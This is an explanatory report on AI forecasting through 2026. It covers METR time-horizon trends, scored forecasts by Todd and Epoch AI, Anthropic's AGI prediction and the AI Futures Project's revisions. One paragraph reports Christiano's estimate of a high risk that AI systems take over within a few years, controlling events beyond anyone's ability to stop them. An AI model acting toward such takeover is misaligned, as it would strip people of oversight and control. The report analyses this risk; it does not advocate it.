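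When a result surprises a forecaster this much, either the forecast or the measurement may be wrong. Suppose that a speedup of this size really had a 4% chance, and that METR would report one 80% of the time if it existed and 10% of the time if it didn't (the 80% and 10% are invented). After such a report, the chance that the speedup was real would be only 25%. Lifland and colleagues instead concluded that their 4% had been too low, which is reasonable for a model with so many guesses in it. They describe their search for the error as highly preliminary.

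Christiano has also become more alarmed, without giving up gradualism. In 2022 he put the chance that AI would transform the world by 2040 at 25%. In lectures in November, he said that he saw a high risk that within three years AI systems would take over, meaning that they would control events and nobody could stop them. He saw some risk of this even within six to twelve months. He thought the odds would be close to even if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He expects AI to improve much faster within a year or two as it automates AI research. He also stressed that every number is a subjective opinion, because no quantitative model or set of comparable cases supports any particular figure.

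Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that most people who fear such outcomes still think they are more likely in a few years than in a few months. It also describes sceptics' arguments that money and computing power may not keep growing as they have, that simulated tests may exaggerate what AI can do in practice, and that AI may get better at AI research without setting off an intelligence explosion. OpenAI's smaller acceleration gives the sceptics' case some support. Ramez Naam is one of the sceptics who makes the argument about tests, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that AGI is decades away.

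### Eighteen months of forecasts, scored

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed short-term forecasts that he and others had made since early 2025. Superforecasters and the public expected the least progress and were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they predicted within six months generally took six to eighteen months.

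| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) score, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
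| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Largest AI company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |

Nearly everyone underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. Todd, who was more optimistic than most about FrontierMath, expected AI to score 97% in 2030, and it reached almost that score more than three years early. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem like one of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. AI did so 28 years earlier. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it, and Gary Marcus dismissed his forecast as "pure fantasy".

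Two of Todd's explanations for his errors bear on the argument from modest progress. In early 2025, he could not tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread small gains at the bottom of a scale. A score that goes from 2% to 4% has doubled, though it looks like a gain of only two points. If a score of 2% doubled every year, it would reach 64% in five years, but someone who added two points a year would expect only 12%.

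Todd graded his own and other people's forecasts, and he chose which ones to include. Most of the questions concerned test scores and revenue, which AI companies work hard to raise. He and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth and employment. Several of the misses came from the same mistake about the trend, so they don't all count separately. The results also depended on the scoring date, since the boldest forecasts looked too fast in similar exercises in August 2025 and February 2026. The scorecard *Situational Awareness* (2026), which grades a well-known 2024 essay of the same name, judged in June that AI revenue was well behind the essay's figure of about $100 billion a year. It cited spring reports of about $25 billion for OpenAI and $20 billion for Anthropic. By Todd's count, the two companies together reached $100 billion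 in July.

A different set of forecasters predicted test scores much more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored the forecasts of 421 people who answered a survey around the start of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of that year was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also almost exactly right about a test of machine-learning engineering, and somewhat too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. But they underestimated cybersecurity scores by 20 points, and they expected AI companies' revenue to be $16 billion when it was actually $30.4 billion. They were not a typical group, since most were early in their careers and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030.

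People in this group who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted the year's results about as accurately as those who expected it later, so the results did little to show who was right about the longer run. One reason is that forecasters can agree about next year's scores but disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Erdil, who disagree about when AGI will arrive largely because they disagree about how closely benchmarks track progress towards it.

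In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes this official forecast, and Greenblatt explains in it why he was sceptical. Anthropic's models have since passed that level in mathematics but have done nothing comparable in most other disciplines. With the deadline close, the forecast currently looks too early, though by much less than most people would have guessed in 2025.

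### Why a steady trend leaves wide odds

Even if everyone agreed that METR's 80% time horizon had reached three hours in April 2026 and would keep growing exponentially, they could still disagree by years about when AGI will arrive. Nobody knows how long a horizon AGI requires or exactly how fast the horizon will double. The table gives the year in which AI would reach each of three horizon lengths that AGI might require, at METR's fastest and slowest measured rates.

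| Horizon that AGI requires | Doubling every 110 days | Doubling every 210 days |
|---|---|---|
| One month of work | 2028 | 2029 |
| One year | 2029 | 2031 |
| Ten years | 2030 | 2033 |

All six dates assume perfectly smooth growth, but forecasters also have to allow for a change in the trend. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, by the writer Scott Alexander, shows how this can spread the odds over decades. Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He gets the early end of that range by extending the trends in time horizons and similar measures. Self-improvement could bring AGI sooner, but he calls this one of the biggest blank spots in his thinking, since nobody knows what happens when there is far more AI talent than computing power to use it on. AGI could come later if computing runs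 short around 2028, or if today's systems turn out to need a kind of memory that note-taking can't replace. The remaining 25%, after 2045, mostly covers the chance that he is fundamentally wrong, but also allows for the outside view, which judges AI by how other technologies have developed rather than by the details of this one.

The AI Futures Project's forecasters allow for mistakes in a similar way, by adjusting their model's results. In August, the model gave Brendan Halstead a 70% chance that AI would take over coding by January 2030. He thought this was too confident and lowered it to 60%, which is what he would get by giving the model a five-in-six chance of being right and assuming a 10% chance of automated coding by 2030 if it was wrong. Lifland had made a larger correction to the project's first model, moving its date for superhuman coding from December 2028 to 2030. In August he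 still thought that had been wise, but he corrected the new model less because the project had tested it more thoroughly. Three months later, he thought both versions were too slow. Forecasters usually allow for unknown mistakes by moving dates later, as if all the mistakes made a model too fast, but the largest known mistake in 2026 made the forecast too slow.

### What the reversals imply

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project expected coding to be fully automated around 2029 or the early 2030s. By November, it expected a more demanding milestone, an AI that could replace the best researchers, in 2027. Forecasters should change their minds when they learn something important, so the revision doesn't show that the earlier forecasts were careless. The project had also warned in February that it would be hard to be very confident by the end of 2026 about whether a takeoff would begin in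 2027. But if one report can move careful forecasters by several years, their earlier dates deserved much less confidence than a single year suggests. In February, events were moving at two-thirds of the pace predicted by the best-known aggressive forecast, but that figure changed within six months, so it was a weak reason to feel safe.

November's alarm calls for the same caution, because it depends heavily on one company's acceleration, on METR's guess about how much of it AI caused, and on evidence that few outsiders have seen. If OpenAI's experience proves more typical, or if Anthropic's pace falls back in the spring, forecasters may well move their dates later again. That would not fully restore the old reassurance, because the forecasters who lengthened their timelines in 2025 never thought the chance of a fast outcome was close to zero. *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* agrees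 with Greenblatt that the exact date of AGI matters less for practical decisions than large changes in the chance of upheaval within a few years. Even after his most reassuring revision, Greenblatt put the chance that AI could do all AI research by the start of 2029 at 15%.
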